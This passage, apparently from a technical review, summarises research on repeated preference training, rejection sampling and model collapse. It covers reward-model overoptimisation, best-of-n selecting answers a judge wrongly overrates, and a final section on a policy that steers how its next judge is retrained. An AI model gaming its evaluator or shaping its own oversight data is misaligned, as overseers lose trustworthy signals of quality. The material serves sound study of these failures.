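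This explains why gains are gradual, why they level off below 100%, and why loops fail when they start from a model that is too weak. But the formula is a lower bound, so a loop may exceed it, and a model outside the range may still improve. The formula also assumes that nearly every question has a success rate not too far below the average, which rules out a test where the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Liu and colleagues prove that working from easy questions to hard ones gives a better guarantee than a fixed mixture, provided that difficulty increases in moderate steps.

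Huang and colleagues derive a matching limit for sharpening. They define the *coverage coefficient* as the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's most probable answer. If that answer typically has a probability of one in a thousand, the coefficient is about 1,000. They prove that any method that learns only by sampling answers and reading their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to this coefficient, up to logarithmic factors. Fine-tuning on best-of-n answers comes close to that minimum. In the worst case the coefficient grows exponentially with the length of the answer, which would make sharpening impractical for long texts. Huang and colleagues argue that it may be small in practice, because language models often find a good answer within a modest number of attempts. They also show that reinforcement learning that deliberately seeks out unlikely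 answers can succeed with poorer coverage if the set of possible models has enough additional structure.

### How much rests on exact retraining

Proofs like these can show what selection does by itself with any judge, even one whose scores are a poor guide to quality, but not how closely a real network matches the calculated result. In their results on selected data alone, Ferbach and colleagues allow the retrained model to be any probability distribution. Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues allow for finite data, but still assume that some model under consideration reproduces the selected answers perfectly. Huang and colleagues call this assumption non-trivial and give an example where it may fail.

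Some evidence suggests that the errors of real networks partly protect variety. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compared small trained models with the Wright-Fisher prediction over repeated retraining. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, and lost variety more slowly than expected from drift. They also retained spurious variants, so some of the extra variety was error. In a loop with a judge, this leakage could be useful because it lets selection act on candidates that an exact copy would never produce. It also means that the limit in the proofs, the best answers the first model could give, is less strict in practice.

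The calculations also treat every prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them. Training on the winning answers to one prompt changes the network's answers to other prompts, and a style that wins often can spread to prompts where nobody selected it. The proofs therefore cover the loss of distinct answers to a single prompt, but not narrowing across prompts.

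## What theory says about reference models, fresh data and mixed preferences

A developer who repeats preference training chooses in each round which model serves as the reference and which model writes the answers to compare. The proofs for a fixed judge mostly omit both choices. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) represented them as two numbers and worked out where the repeated training ends up.

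### A reference model that follows the policy

Their analysis uses identity preference optimisation (IPO), a close relative of DPO that does without hidden scores. People prefer answer i to answer j with probability P_ij, and these probabilities need not fit any single ranking. IPO maximises the policy's chance of beating an answer drawn from a sampling distribution μ, minus the usual KL penalty. The best policy is

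$$\pi^*(i) \;\propto\; \pi_{ref}(i)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j P_{ij}\,\mu_j\Big)$$

The sum is answer i's average win rate against the sampled opponents. Chen and colleagues use β for the inverse of the KL weight, so a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty. The formulas here use the KL weight itself.

The first setting, α, fixes how far the reference model follows the policy. At α = 0 the reference is always the same base model, at α = 1 it is the current policy, and in between it is a weighted average of the two on the log scale. The second setting, λ, is the share of compared answers that come from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed source π₀, such as an older model. One round then gives, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one,

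$$\log \pi_{t+1}(i) = \alpha \log \pi_t(i) + (1-\alpha)\log \pi_{ref}(i) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j P_{ij}\big(\lambda\,\pi_t(j) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0(j)\big)$$

Chen and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a single limit from any starting point, with every answer keeping some probability, if

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\lVert P - \tfrac12 \big\rVert < 1$$

The norm is the largest singular value of the table of preferences after subtracting ½ from each entry. It measures how far people's choices are from coin flips. A fixed reference, a strong penalty and a small share of on-policy data all help meet the condition.

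Without it, the loop may never settle. Preferences can run in a circle, for instance when one recipe beats a second on taste, the second beats a third on cost, and the third beats the first on speed. Suppose each of three answers beats the next with probability ½ + a, and both the base model and the fixed source give all three equal shares. Equal shares are then a resting point of the loop, but an unstable one if

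$$\alpha^2 + \frac{1}{3}\Big(\frac{a\lambda}{\beta}\Big)^2 > 1$$

Once the policy favours one answer, most comparisons are against that answer, so the answer that beats it becomes more likely, and the policy's preference moves around the circle. If each answer beats the next one in the circle 70% of the time (a = 0.2), all data are on-policy and β = 0.1, the policy oscillates even with a fixed reference. At β = 0.2, it oscillates only if α is above 0.82. Halving the on-policy share has the same effect as doubling the KL weight. At α = 1, the policy oscillates with any on-policy share above zero.

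The gap between the two conditions is wide. For the same circular preferences at β = 0.2, the convergence proof covers only α below 0.13. Between 0.13 and 0.82, the equal split attracts policies that start close to it, but the theorem does not cover those that start far away.

When preferences form a consistent ranking, the danger is concentration. Chen and colleagues assume *strong transitivity*: if A ranks above B and B above C, people prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C. Every Bradley-Terry model satisfies this. At α = 1, entropy eventually falls in every round and goes to zero, with all probability on the top answer. For α below 1 and some off-policy data, the top answer's share eventually stays above

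$$1 - \frac{1}{\exp\!\Big(\dfrac{\lambda\delta}{2\beta(1-\alpha)}\Big) - 1}$$

where δ is positive and grows with how clearly comparisons against the fixed source separate neighbouring answers. As β(1 − α) shrinks, this bound approaches 100%. Chen and colleagues report the same kinds of behaviour for DPO.

### What fresh comparisons change

On-policy data widen the gap in probability between the best answers. Suppose a prompt has two good answers and 98 poor ones, with Bradley-Terry scores of 2 and 1 for the good ones and −3 for the rest. The two good answers beat a poor one 99.3% and 98.2% of the time, so comparisons with poor answers barely distinguish them, but the better one beats the other 73% of the time. If the opponents are spread evenly over all 100 answers, one IPO step with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference makes the better answer 1.2 times as likely as the runner-up. If the policy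 has already dropped the poor answers and supplies the opponents, the better answer becomes 10 times as likely. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for rankings with a small group of good answers and a long tail of bad ones.

Sharper comparisons can also correct mistakes. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 90% of the time. With evenly spread opponents, B has an average win rate of 62% and A only 53%, so IPO favours B even though people prefer A to either alternative. If 90% of the opponents are A or B in equal parts, A moves ahead, 52.8% to 51.8%. Chen and colleagues show that no fixed sampling distribution ranks an option that beats all others first for every set of preferences, but that each set has a distribution that does. Fresh data can therefore improve the ranking while reducing variety.

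Chen and colleagues tested whether these effects arise with realistic preferences using HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored answers on attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. They took prompts with four answers, picked an attribute at random for each pair of answers, and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. This gave 118 cyclic cases and 4,924 strongly transitive ones. They ran the update formula on each case for 3,000 rounds from a uniform start. In the cyclic cases, average oscillation grew with α and λ/β. In the transitive cases, raising either drove entropy sharply towards zero.

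These runs apply the formula to four fixed answers, without a language model. The cycles also arise partly from the method, since judging one pair on helpfulness and the next on verbosity can create a circle that no single rater would endorse. The counts are therefore poor evidence of how common circular preferences are, but they do show that collapse can occur outside specially constructed examples.

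### Two answers, worked through

With only two answers, the whole process reduces to one line. Let a share p of people prefer A to B. A's average win rate exceeds B's by p − ½ whichever mixture of opponents the developer uses, so λ cancels. If ℓ is the log-odds of A, one round gives

$$\ell_{t+1} = \alpha\,\ell_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{ref} + \frac{p-\tfrac12}{\beta}$$

and for α below 1 the log-odds settle at

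$$\ell^* = \ell_{ref} + \frac{p-\tfrac12}{\beta(1-\alpha)}$$

A uniform reference has ℓ_ref = 0. The table shows A's share for p = 0.6 and β = 0.5, starting from an even split.

| Rounds | α = 0.5 | α = 0.95 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 64% | 65% |
| 10 | 60% | 83% | 88% |
| 20 | 60% | 93% | 98% |
| Limit | 60% | 98% | none short of 100% |

Repeated rounds converge to the policy that a single round would give with a fixed reference and a KL weight of β(1 − α). At α = 0.95, a nominal weight of 0.5 therefore acts in the long run like a weight of 0.025. After three rounds, a reference that mostly follows the policy is almost impossible to tell from one that follows it completely, so a short experiment would not show which limit applies.

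This helps to reconcile two claims by Chen and colleagues that seem to conflict. They write that anchoring to a fixed reference prevents complete collapse, but also that a more diverse reference cannot fundamentally prevent concentration, because its influence is diluted geometrically over the rounds. Anchoring keeps the limit finite, but the formula divides the preference term by 1 − α and leaves the reference term unchanged, so for α close enough to 1 the preferences outweigh any given reference. The dilution argument is less convincing, because although the starting policy fades by a factor of α each round, the developer adds the reference again every time, and the reference enters the limit at full strength. A reference that gave A only 1.8% would hold the α = 0.95 limit at an even split.

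The example also shows that the general theorems are conservative. With fully on-policy data and α = 0.95, the policy converges even though the convergence condition fails. With half the data on-policy and the same α, the collapse bound gives no information, although the true share is 98%.

### How much a majority gains

Reward-based methods amplify a majority more strongly than IPO does. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider a population in which a share p prefers one of two answers. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to their choices gives the two answers a score gap of log(p/(1 − p)), and the KL-penalised objective divides that gap by β. The best policy for both reinforcement learning and DPO is therefore

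$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{ref}(y)\,p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

where p(y) is the share of people who prefer y. With a 60/40 split, a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the majority answer gets 98%. IPO at the same KL weight would give it 73%, because it works with the difference p − ½, which can never exceed a half, whereas log-odds have no upper limit. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1.

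After one round at β = 1, the policy matches the population's 60/40 split. If each round uses the previous policy as its reference, t rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round with a KL weight of 1/t. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore give the majority preference the same 98% share as one round at β = 0.1.

Slocum and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the KL penalty, which rewards both entropy and answers that are likely under the reference model. Lowering β weakens both rewards, so they propose setting the two separately. Their diagnosis is slightly misleading, because without any penalty the majority answer would get 100% of the probability. The penalty keeps some probability on the minority answer, but at the usual settings it is too weak to keep much there.

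Whether amplification does harm depends on why people disagree. If 40% of cooks really prefer an omelette, a policy that suggests fried rice 98% of the time serves them badly. If everyone prefers fried rice and 40% of the labels are mistakes, suggesting it 98% of the time is closer to what people want than suggesting it 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the pairs in the dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. One vote per pair is not enough to tell real differences in preference from labelling mistakes.

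### Whether the objective has more than one peak

The same arithmetic applies to any reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that much of the lost variety is no failure of training, because the objective itself often has a narrow optimum. They compare two answers under the optimal policy:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(y_1)}{\pi_{ref}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

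If the reference model gives two answers the same probability, a reward gap of 0.1 with a KL weight of β = 0.001 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. But whether β is small depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

If two answers have equal rewards, the target keeps the reference model's odds between them at any β, as does a loop that keeps every correct answer. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multi-peaked only if all high-reward answers have high probability. By that standard, a target with 15-to-1 odds between two correct answers has a single peak. This narrowness comes from the reference model rather than from diversity lost during training.

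Between these cases, β determines which answer is more likely. In one simulation, the first of two good answers had reward 0.75 and log-probability −4.05 under the reference, and the second had reward 1.0 and log-probability −5.95. The formula makes them equally likely at β = 0.13. A larger β favours the answer that is more likely under the reference, and a smaller β favours the one with the higher reward, so both stay common only in a narrow range of values of β around this point.

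Many researchers instead blame the direction of the KL divergence. The usual "reverse" penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), is reputed to settle on one peak, and the "forward" penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), to cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from fitting a model that is too simple, such as one bell curve to two peaks. A model flexible enough to represent the whole target can reach it with either penalty. The forward penalty also leads to a different target, whose probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ makes them add up to one. For two answers with equal reference probabilities, a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, this target is still lopsided, with the better answer 200 times as likely as the other. The ratio under the reverse penalty is about 10⁴³, so the choice of penalty matters more here than their summary suggests.

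*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) defends the older account. It shows that ordinary reward maximisation amounts to minimising the reverse KL divergence to a target distribution, which concentrates on the highest-reward answer as the entropy term vanishes. It proposes approximating the forward divergence instead. Part of the dispute disappears if training finds the exact optimum, because both divergences to a given target are then zero. The direction matters when training stops early or the network cannot represent the target, and one or the other usually happens in practice.

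In an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues, training narrowed the output more than the optimum predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. The optimum should keep the base model's odds between the two. Yet across several KL weights and repeated runs, all but one of the standard runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Changing the rewards to make the optimum even helped many runs keep both numbers, so the optimum affects the outcome, but something in the training process also narrowed the output.

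*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a cleaner case, in which GRPO trained a policy on a grid with several equally rewarded corners arranged symmetrically. The policy put most of its probability on one corner. This agrees with the toy experiment by Lochab and colleagues, in which chance determined which of three equal answers survived.

### Losing answers without any judge

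Random drift can remove rare answers from finite samples even without a judge. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies models that learn only from samples of the previous model's output. If each model copies its sample exactly, one answer eventually has all the probability, because the process can't stop changing until then. The chance that a particular answer survives equals its original share. With a 60/40 split, the minority answer takes over in 40% of runs, whereas under selection by a fixed judge, the judge's favourite takes over.

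Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar result for a bell curve repeatedly refitted to a fixed number of samples from the previous fit. Its variance shrinks to zero, while its expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. They also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later generation on text generated by the one before. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text, where lower perplexity means better prediction. In later generations, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when no original data remained, but only a little when each training set included a random 10% of the original data. The generated text increasingly clustered around passages that the first model considered likely, though some of it became stranger than anything the first model would produce. However, they generated the text with beam search, which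 selects for high-probability continuations, so the experiment overstates what random sampling alone would do.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that such studies discard the old data each time. If developers add each generation's output to all the earlier data, the damage stays limited. In linear regression, for example, each generation adds noise to the estimate. When new data replace old, every generation adds the same amount, and after 100 generations the error is about 100 times the first model's. When data accumulate, generation i supplies 1/i of the pool, so its noise has weight 1/i². These weights sum to less than 1.65 however many generations follow. A larger dataset alone does not limit the error. If the training set grows at the same rate but contains only the newest model's output, the weights are 1/i, and their sum grows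 without limit, reaching about 5 after 100 generations.

They tested this by training small language models from scratch on simple children's stories for five generations. The loss on held-out stories rose when synthetic text replaced the old data, and stayed level or fell when it was added to that data. Image autoencoders were a partial exception, because their error still rose slowly with accumulated data. The faces they generated continued to vary in gender but lost rare details, such as glasses, that the original data would ideally have preserved.

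Later work supports the argument but adds conditions. *Collapse or Thrive* confirms that full replacement causes collapse in two statistical estimation problems and in language-model fine-tuning. *When Models Don't Collapse* proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data goes to zero, but only under standard statistical assumptions. Without some of these assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast even with the original data still in the training set.

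### Keeping original data in a loop with a judge

None of these results on accumulation includes a judge, and selection changes the outcome. Ferbach and colleagues analyse a loop in which a share s of each training set consists of selected answers and the rest comes from a fixed source, either real data or samples from the first model:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = (1-s)\,\pi_{ref}(y) + s\,\pi_t(y)\,H_t(y)$$

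H is the factor by which selection among K candidates multiplies an answer's probability. Because of the first term, an answer's probability can't fall below 1 − s times its probability in the fixed source. If half the data comes from that source, an answer that has a 2% probability there never drops below 1%.

Ferbach and colleagues also limit how far the policy can move in total. Since H is always below K, the probabilities of favoured answers cannot run away if s is less than 1/K, and then

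$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) \le \log\frac{1-s}{1-sK}$$

With four candidates, the guarantee requires selected data to make up less than 25% of the training mixture. At 20%, the policy moves at most 1.39 nats from its starting point, and the average of e^r stays above its starting value, so the loop improves the output without drifting indefinitely. In the paper's test on small images, with one part selected to two parts real data, the class proportions stayed roughly even while the reward rose and then levelled off. The guarantee doesn't cover that mixture for three or more candidates, so its condition is probably stricter than necessary.

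Suppose a model initially gives answers A and B 50% of the time each, and a judge who always prefers A chooses between two candidates each time. Suppose also that each retrained model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data. The table shows B's share when the developer trains only on the newest winners, pools equal-sized sets of winners with the original data, or keeps half of every training set original.

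| Rounds | Newest winners only | Everything pooled | Half original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 24% | 30% |
| 10 | practically 0% | 11% | 29% |

Pooling greatly slows the loss of B but doesn't stop it, because the original data make up a shrinking share of the pool. Only a fixed share of original data maintains B permanently, but B then stays at 29% even if it is wrong.

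This is consistent with the claim by Chen and colleagues that mixing in a diverse baseline cannot prevent concentration. In their loop, the baseline supplies answers for comparison, and training still makes the losing answers less likely. In the loop of Ferbach and colleagues, the policy imitates the original data without any ranking. A developer who adds old answers to the pool of candidates therefore gets much less protection against concentration than one who adds them directly to the training set.

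### Two judges that take turns

Original data are not the only possible protection. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, study a loop with two judges who want different things. For each selection, judge 1 decides with probability q and judge 2 with probability 1 − q, using the soft choice rule from Ferbach and colleagues. With many candidates, a round multiplies the probability of answer y by

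$$W_t(y) = q\,\frac{e^{r_1(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r_1}]} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r_2}]}$$

The averages in the denominators counteract the loss of each judge's favourites. As judge 1's favourites become rare, the average of e^{r₁} falls, so each remaining favourite gets a larger boost. Judge 1 still selects a share q of the next training set, however few of its favourites remain. A single score fitted to everyone's votes lacks this correction.

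How well this works depends on *leakage*, the extent to which one judge also rewards the other's favourites. Take two answers, where judge 1 scores A higher than B by Δ points and judge 2 does the reverse. Setting the multipliers of A and B equal gives A's final share:

$$a = \frac{q-(1-q)\,e^{-\Delta}}{1-e^{-\Delta}}$$

or zero if this is negative. With a large gap, the share approaches q. If judge 1 makes 10% of the selections, A ends at 5.8% when the gap is 3 points but disappears when it is 2. A judge who is rarely consulted needs strong preferences to have any lasting effect.

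Falahati and colleagues prove a version for whole regions of answers. Call an answer near-optimal for a judge if it scores within ε of that judge's maximum, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the drops in each judge's score between its own best answer and the best the other region can offer, apart from this tolerance. With leakage factors κᵢ = exp(−(Δᵢ − 2ε)), the final share of judge 1's region, if the shares settle, satisfies

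$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}$$

With equal turns and ε = 0.1, gaps of 3 points keep the share between 47% and 53%, while with gaps of 1 point it can range from 9% to 91%. If q lies between κ₁ and 1 − κ₂, both regions remain even if their shares never fully settle.

The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that the two regions do not overlap, and that the first model gives both some probability. It also assumes that every answer outside the two regions loses probability in every round, so it does not cover cases where a good compromise exists. Suppose A scores 3 with judge 1 and 0 with judge 2, B scores the reverse, and the judges take equal turns. Once A and B share the probability equally, an answer that scores 2 with both judges gradually disappears. The probability of an answer that scores 2.5 with both grows by 16% a round at first, and that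 answer eventually replaces A and B, leaving a single answer despite the two judges. Falahati and colleagues found the same change in simulations with two clusters of points. As they moved the judges' favourite points closer together, the output abruptly merged into a compromise region.

The number of candidates, K, matters just as much. In the limit of strongly opposed judges, an answer that has become rare can grow only if qK is greater than 1, because its judge can pick it only when it appears among the candidates. For q = 0.3, A ends at 30% with 16 candidates, at 12% with four, and at zero with two. With two candidates, the answer preferred by the judge who decides more often completely displaces the other. Training on the winner of each pair therefore amplifies the majority preference even if the developer never combines the judges' scores.

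Their experiments on small pictures in ten classes fit the theory when the judges had equal influence. Repeated retraining left 3.0 effective classes with two judges who each favoured one class, and 5.4 with five judges. With a 30/70 split between two judges, only 1.04 remained, whereas a 30/70 mixture of two classes would have 1.8 effective classes. Finite candidate sets and imperfect retraining are both possible reasons for the difference. A test with GPT-2 used two target lengths as the competing preferences, and lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart. The test measured only length, not variety of content.

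In the idealised case with no leakage, Falahati and colleagues show that a final share of q is also the weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing gains between parties. They present this as a fair compromise, but the developer sets q by choosing how often to consult each judge. The guarantee covers variety between the two regions but not within them. Within a region, selection works much as it does with a single judge, so the loop can end with little more than one kind of answer per judge.

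## Simulations with a judge that can be wrong

The proofs for exact retraining take the judge's scores as given. If the scores are wrong, a loop that converges on the highest-scoring answer converges on the wrong one. Measuring the damage with real raters is expensive, because they would have to grade the policy's answers repeatedly during training. Researchers therefore simulate the raters with a large *gold* reward model, which supplies every preference label and whose score is defined as true quality. A smaller reward model learns from those labels and serves as the judge. The policy trains only against this judge, and the researchers then score its answers with the gold model to see whether they improved.

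*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains why the simulated judge is smaller than its teacher. Human preferences are too complex for a network of limited capacity to capture, so the simulated judge should also be too small to copy its teacher perfectly.

### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this design. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and their judges had between 3 million and 3 billion. For best-of-n, the average gold score followed

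$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{init})}$$

where a sets how fast quality improves at first and b how quickly the judge's errors undo the gain. Quality peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which means four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted a run with n up to 60,000.

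Quality declines slowly as n increases, because KL grows only logarithmically with n. If quality peaks at n = 100, the gain disappears at about n = 5 million. No one draws that many answers per prompt, but eleven rounds of best-of-4 apply almost as much selection if the judge is fixed and retraining is exact.

On a single prompt the effect is erratic. Gao and colleagues print the winners for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a judge of 12 million parameters:

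| n | Winning answer, in short | Judge's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 finds the right answer, and further sampling replaces it.

Larger judges and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

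More data brings diminishing returns, though. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, judges of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each judge, they chose the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. That score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and their theory gives an upper limit of the same form on the possible gain. Doubling this limit requires raising the number of relevant comparisons to roughly its fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. For the smallest judge, log M fitted almost as well (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

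The theory assumes that someone picks the pairs to compare without knowing which answers are good. A loop that collects new comparisons on an improved policy's answers breaks that assumption, so each label may be more informative.

### Why rare errors matter more as n grows

Random noise in the judge's scores can't explain the decline. If the judge's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any rise in the score is real improvement, however hard one selects. True quality falls only if the errors get worse among the answers that selection favours. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a judge trained on data where longer answers were always better keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps.

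Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this into a bound. With scores between 0 and 1 and constants left out, the quality that best-of-n loses against a good comparison policy is at most

$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

provided that n is large enough compared with C. C measures *coverage*: how many times likelier the comparison policy's answers are under that policy than under the one being sampled, averaged over the answers it gives. ε is the judge's root-mean-square error over the sampled policy's own answers. Drawing more candidates shrinks the first term, because a good answer is more likely to turn up. It also raises the second, because an answer that the judge badly overrates is more likely to turn up as well.

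ε is an average over typical answers, but best-of-n selects the answers the judge scores highest. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are good, 89.9% are mediocre, and 0.1% are bad but get the judge's top score. The judge ranks all the other answers correctly. A developer who checks 100 random answers has a 90% chance of finding no error.

| Candidates | Exact rounds of best-of-4 | Good answer wins | Overrated answer wins |
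|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 34% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 2 | 80% | 2% |
| 64 | 3 | 94% | 6% |
| 256 | 4 | 77% | 23% |
| 1,024 | 5 | 36% | 64% |
| 4,096 | 6 | 2% | 98% |

With the same judge throughout, the process looks very successful after three rounds but has failed badly after six. The judge's own scores rise in every round.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot avoid the √n growth in the worst case. They propose a sampling rule that multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, up to a cap. If the factor is capped at 20, the probability of the overrated answer in the example can never exceed 2%.

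They tested both rules on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with an answer key, so they needed no gold model. With 8,192 candidates from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to ordinary sampling when the judge was a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. With three stronger judges, it raised accuracy by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. The capped rule turned the loss with the weak judge into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error, and made little difference with the two strongest judges.

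In a loop, C falls because good answers become more common, but ε can rise as the policy moves away from the judge's training data.

### Four rounds with a retrained judge

The obvious remedy is to retrain the judge on fresh comparisons, as Meta did about once a week for its Llama 2 chat models. Gao and colleagues predicted how much this should help in reinforcement learning, where their fitted curve has a log d in place of the second d. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal steps, each with a fresh judge, the final score is

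$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

A second round adds 0.69bd, a third 0.41bd, and a fourth 0.29bd. The formula assumes that a and b are the same in every round and that each round starts from the previous round's policy. Gao and colleagues did not test it.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such a loop. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million and the judge 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each of four rounds, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the better one, and a new judge learned from the labels. The policy then trained against the judge for 6,000 steps of PPO, with a KL weight of only 0.0001. Most results average eight runs. Wolf and colleagues varied three choices:

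| Choice in each round | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to train the judge | Newest only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything pooled | Pooling did best, and sampling slightly better than newest only |
| Score used to train the policy | Newest judge; mean or minimum of all judges' scores; one judge with averaged weights | Little difference with 70-million-parameter judges |
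| Starting policy | Original fine-tuned model; latest policy; a blend of the previous round's start and end | The original model was the most robust |

In the first round, once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, the gold score fell below zero, which was worse than at the start of training. In the fourth round, all three ways of choosing comparisons kept the score positive when the policy restarted from the original model. Two of them trained the judge on no more comparisons than in the first round, so comparing the policy's current answers helped even without more data.

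Pooling added a further gain, mostly between 50 and 200 nats. This may be partly because 1,000 comparisons are very few. Gao and colleagues' judges needed about 2,000 to do much better than chance, and pooling reaches that number in the second round, though the threshold may differ for other models.

Gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every combination of choices. Within a round, the judge's scores matched the gold model's best while the policy's answers resembled those in the judge's training data, and the mismatch grew again as the policy moved away from them. Larger judges changed the ranking of methods somewhat. With judges of 160 million parameters, taking the mean or the minimum of all the judges' scores performed nearly as well as pooling by the fourth round.

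When each round restarts from the original model, the policy loses everything it learned in earlier rounds, and progress carries over only through the judge's training data. Each final policy is only one round of training away from the original, so neither the effect of selection nor the loss of variety compounds across rounds. Singh and colleagues restarted their loop in the same way, for a different reason.

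Wolf and colleagues tested continuing from the latest policy each round, with fixed-size samples of comparisons from all rounds. The policy overoptimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. When they used the same sampling rule but restarted the policy each round, the score improved every time. This is evidence against Gao and colleagues' formula, which describes a policy that continues from one round to the next.

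Wolf and colleagues blame falling entropy. This is plausible, because when a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, the gold model has only two near-copies to compare and the next round of training has little to select from. But they varied the starting policy, not entropy itself, so the policy may also have been stuck for other reasons. The blend improved steadily on average and worked better with the larger judge, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

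Three exact rounds of best-of-4 move a policy at most 3.2 nats from its start, far less than 200 nats. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Still, a developer who runs two or three rounds of rejection sampling should expect milder problems than Wolf and colleagues found.

### How a policy shapes its next judge

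The policy's answers are also the next judge's training data, so the policy influences how its successor gets scored. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, asked what a policy would do if training took this influence into account. They treat the loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the judge responds by retraining. The best policy then maximises an *effective reward*:

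$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle g,\; I(x,y)\big\rangle$$

The first term is the current judge's score. In the second term, I(x,y) is the change in the judge's parameters if the answer y gets slightly more weight in retraining, and g is the direction of parameter change that would raise the average score of the policy's answers. Their inner product, the *steering term*, therefore measures how giving this answer now affects the scores the policy will receive later.

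Computing it exactly for a large network is impractical. A simpler version considers only the effect on the answer's own score:

$$-\,\big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\lVert \nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\rVert^2$$

where U is true quality and φ stands for the judge's parameters. The term is negative for overrated answers, because retraining will lower their scores, and positive for underrated ones. Standard training leaves it out and pursues whatever the judge overrates at the moment. By the time new labels correct one error, the policy may have moved on to another. Gauthier and colleagues call the result *alignment collapse*.

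Their argument that including the full steering term makes a policy correct itself is only partly convincing. The full term rewards any answer whose label later raises the policy's average score, even if the label does so by leading the judge to overrate other answers. The simplified version lacks this incentive, since accurate labels move an answer's own score towards the truth.

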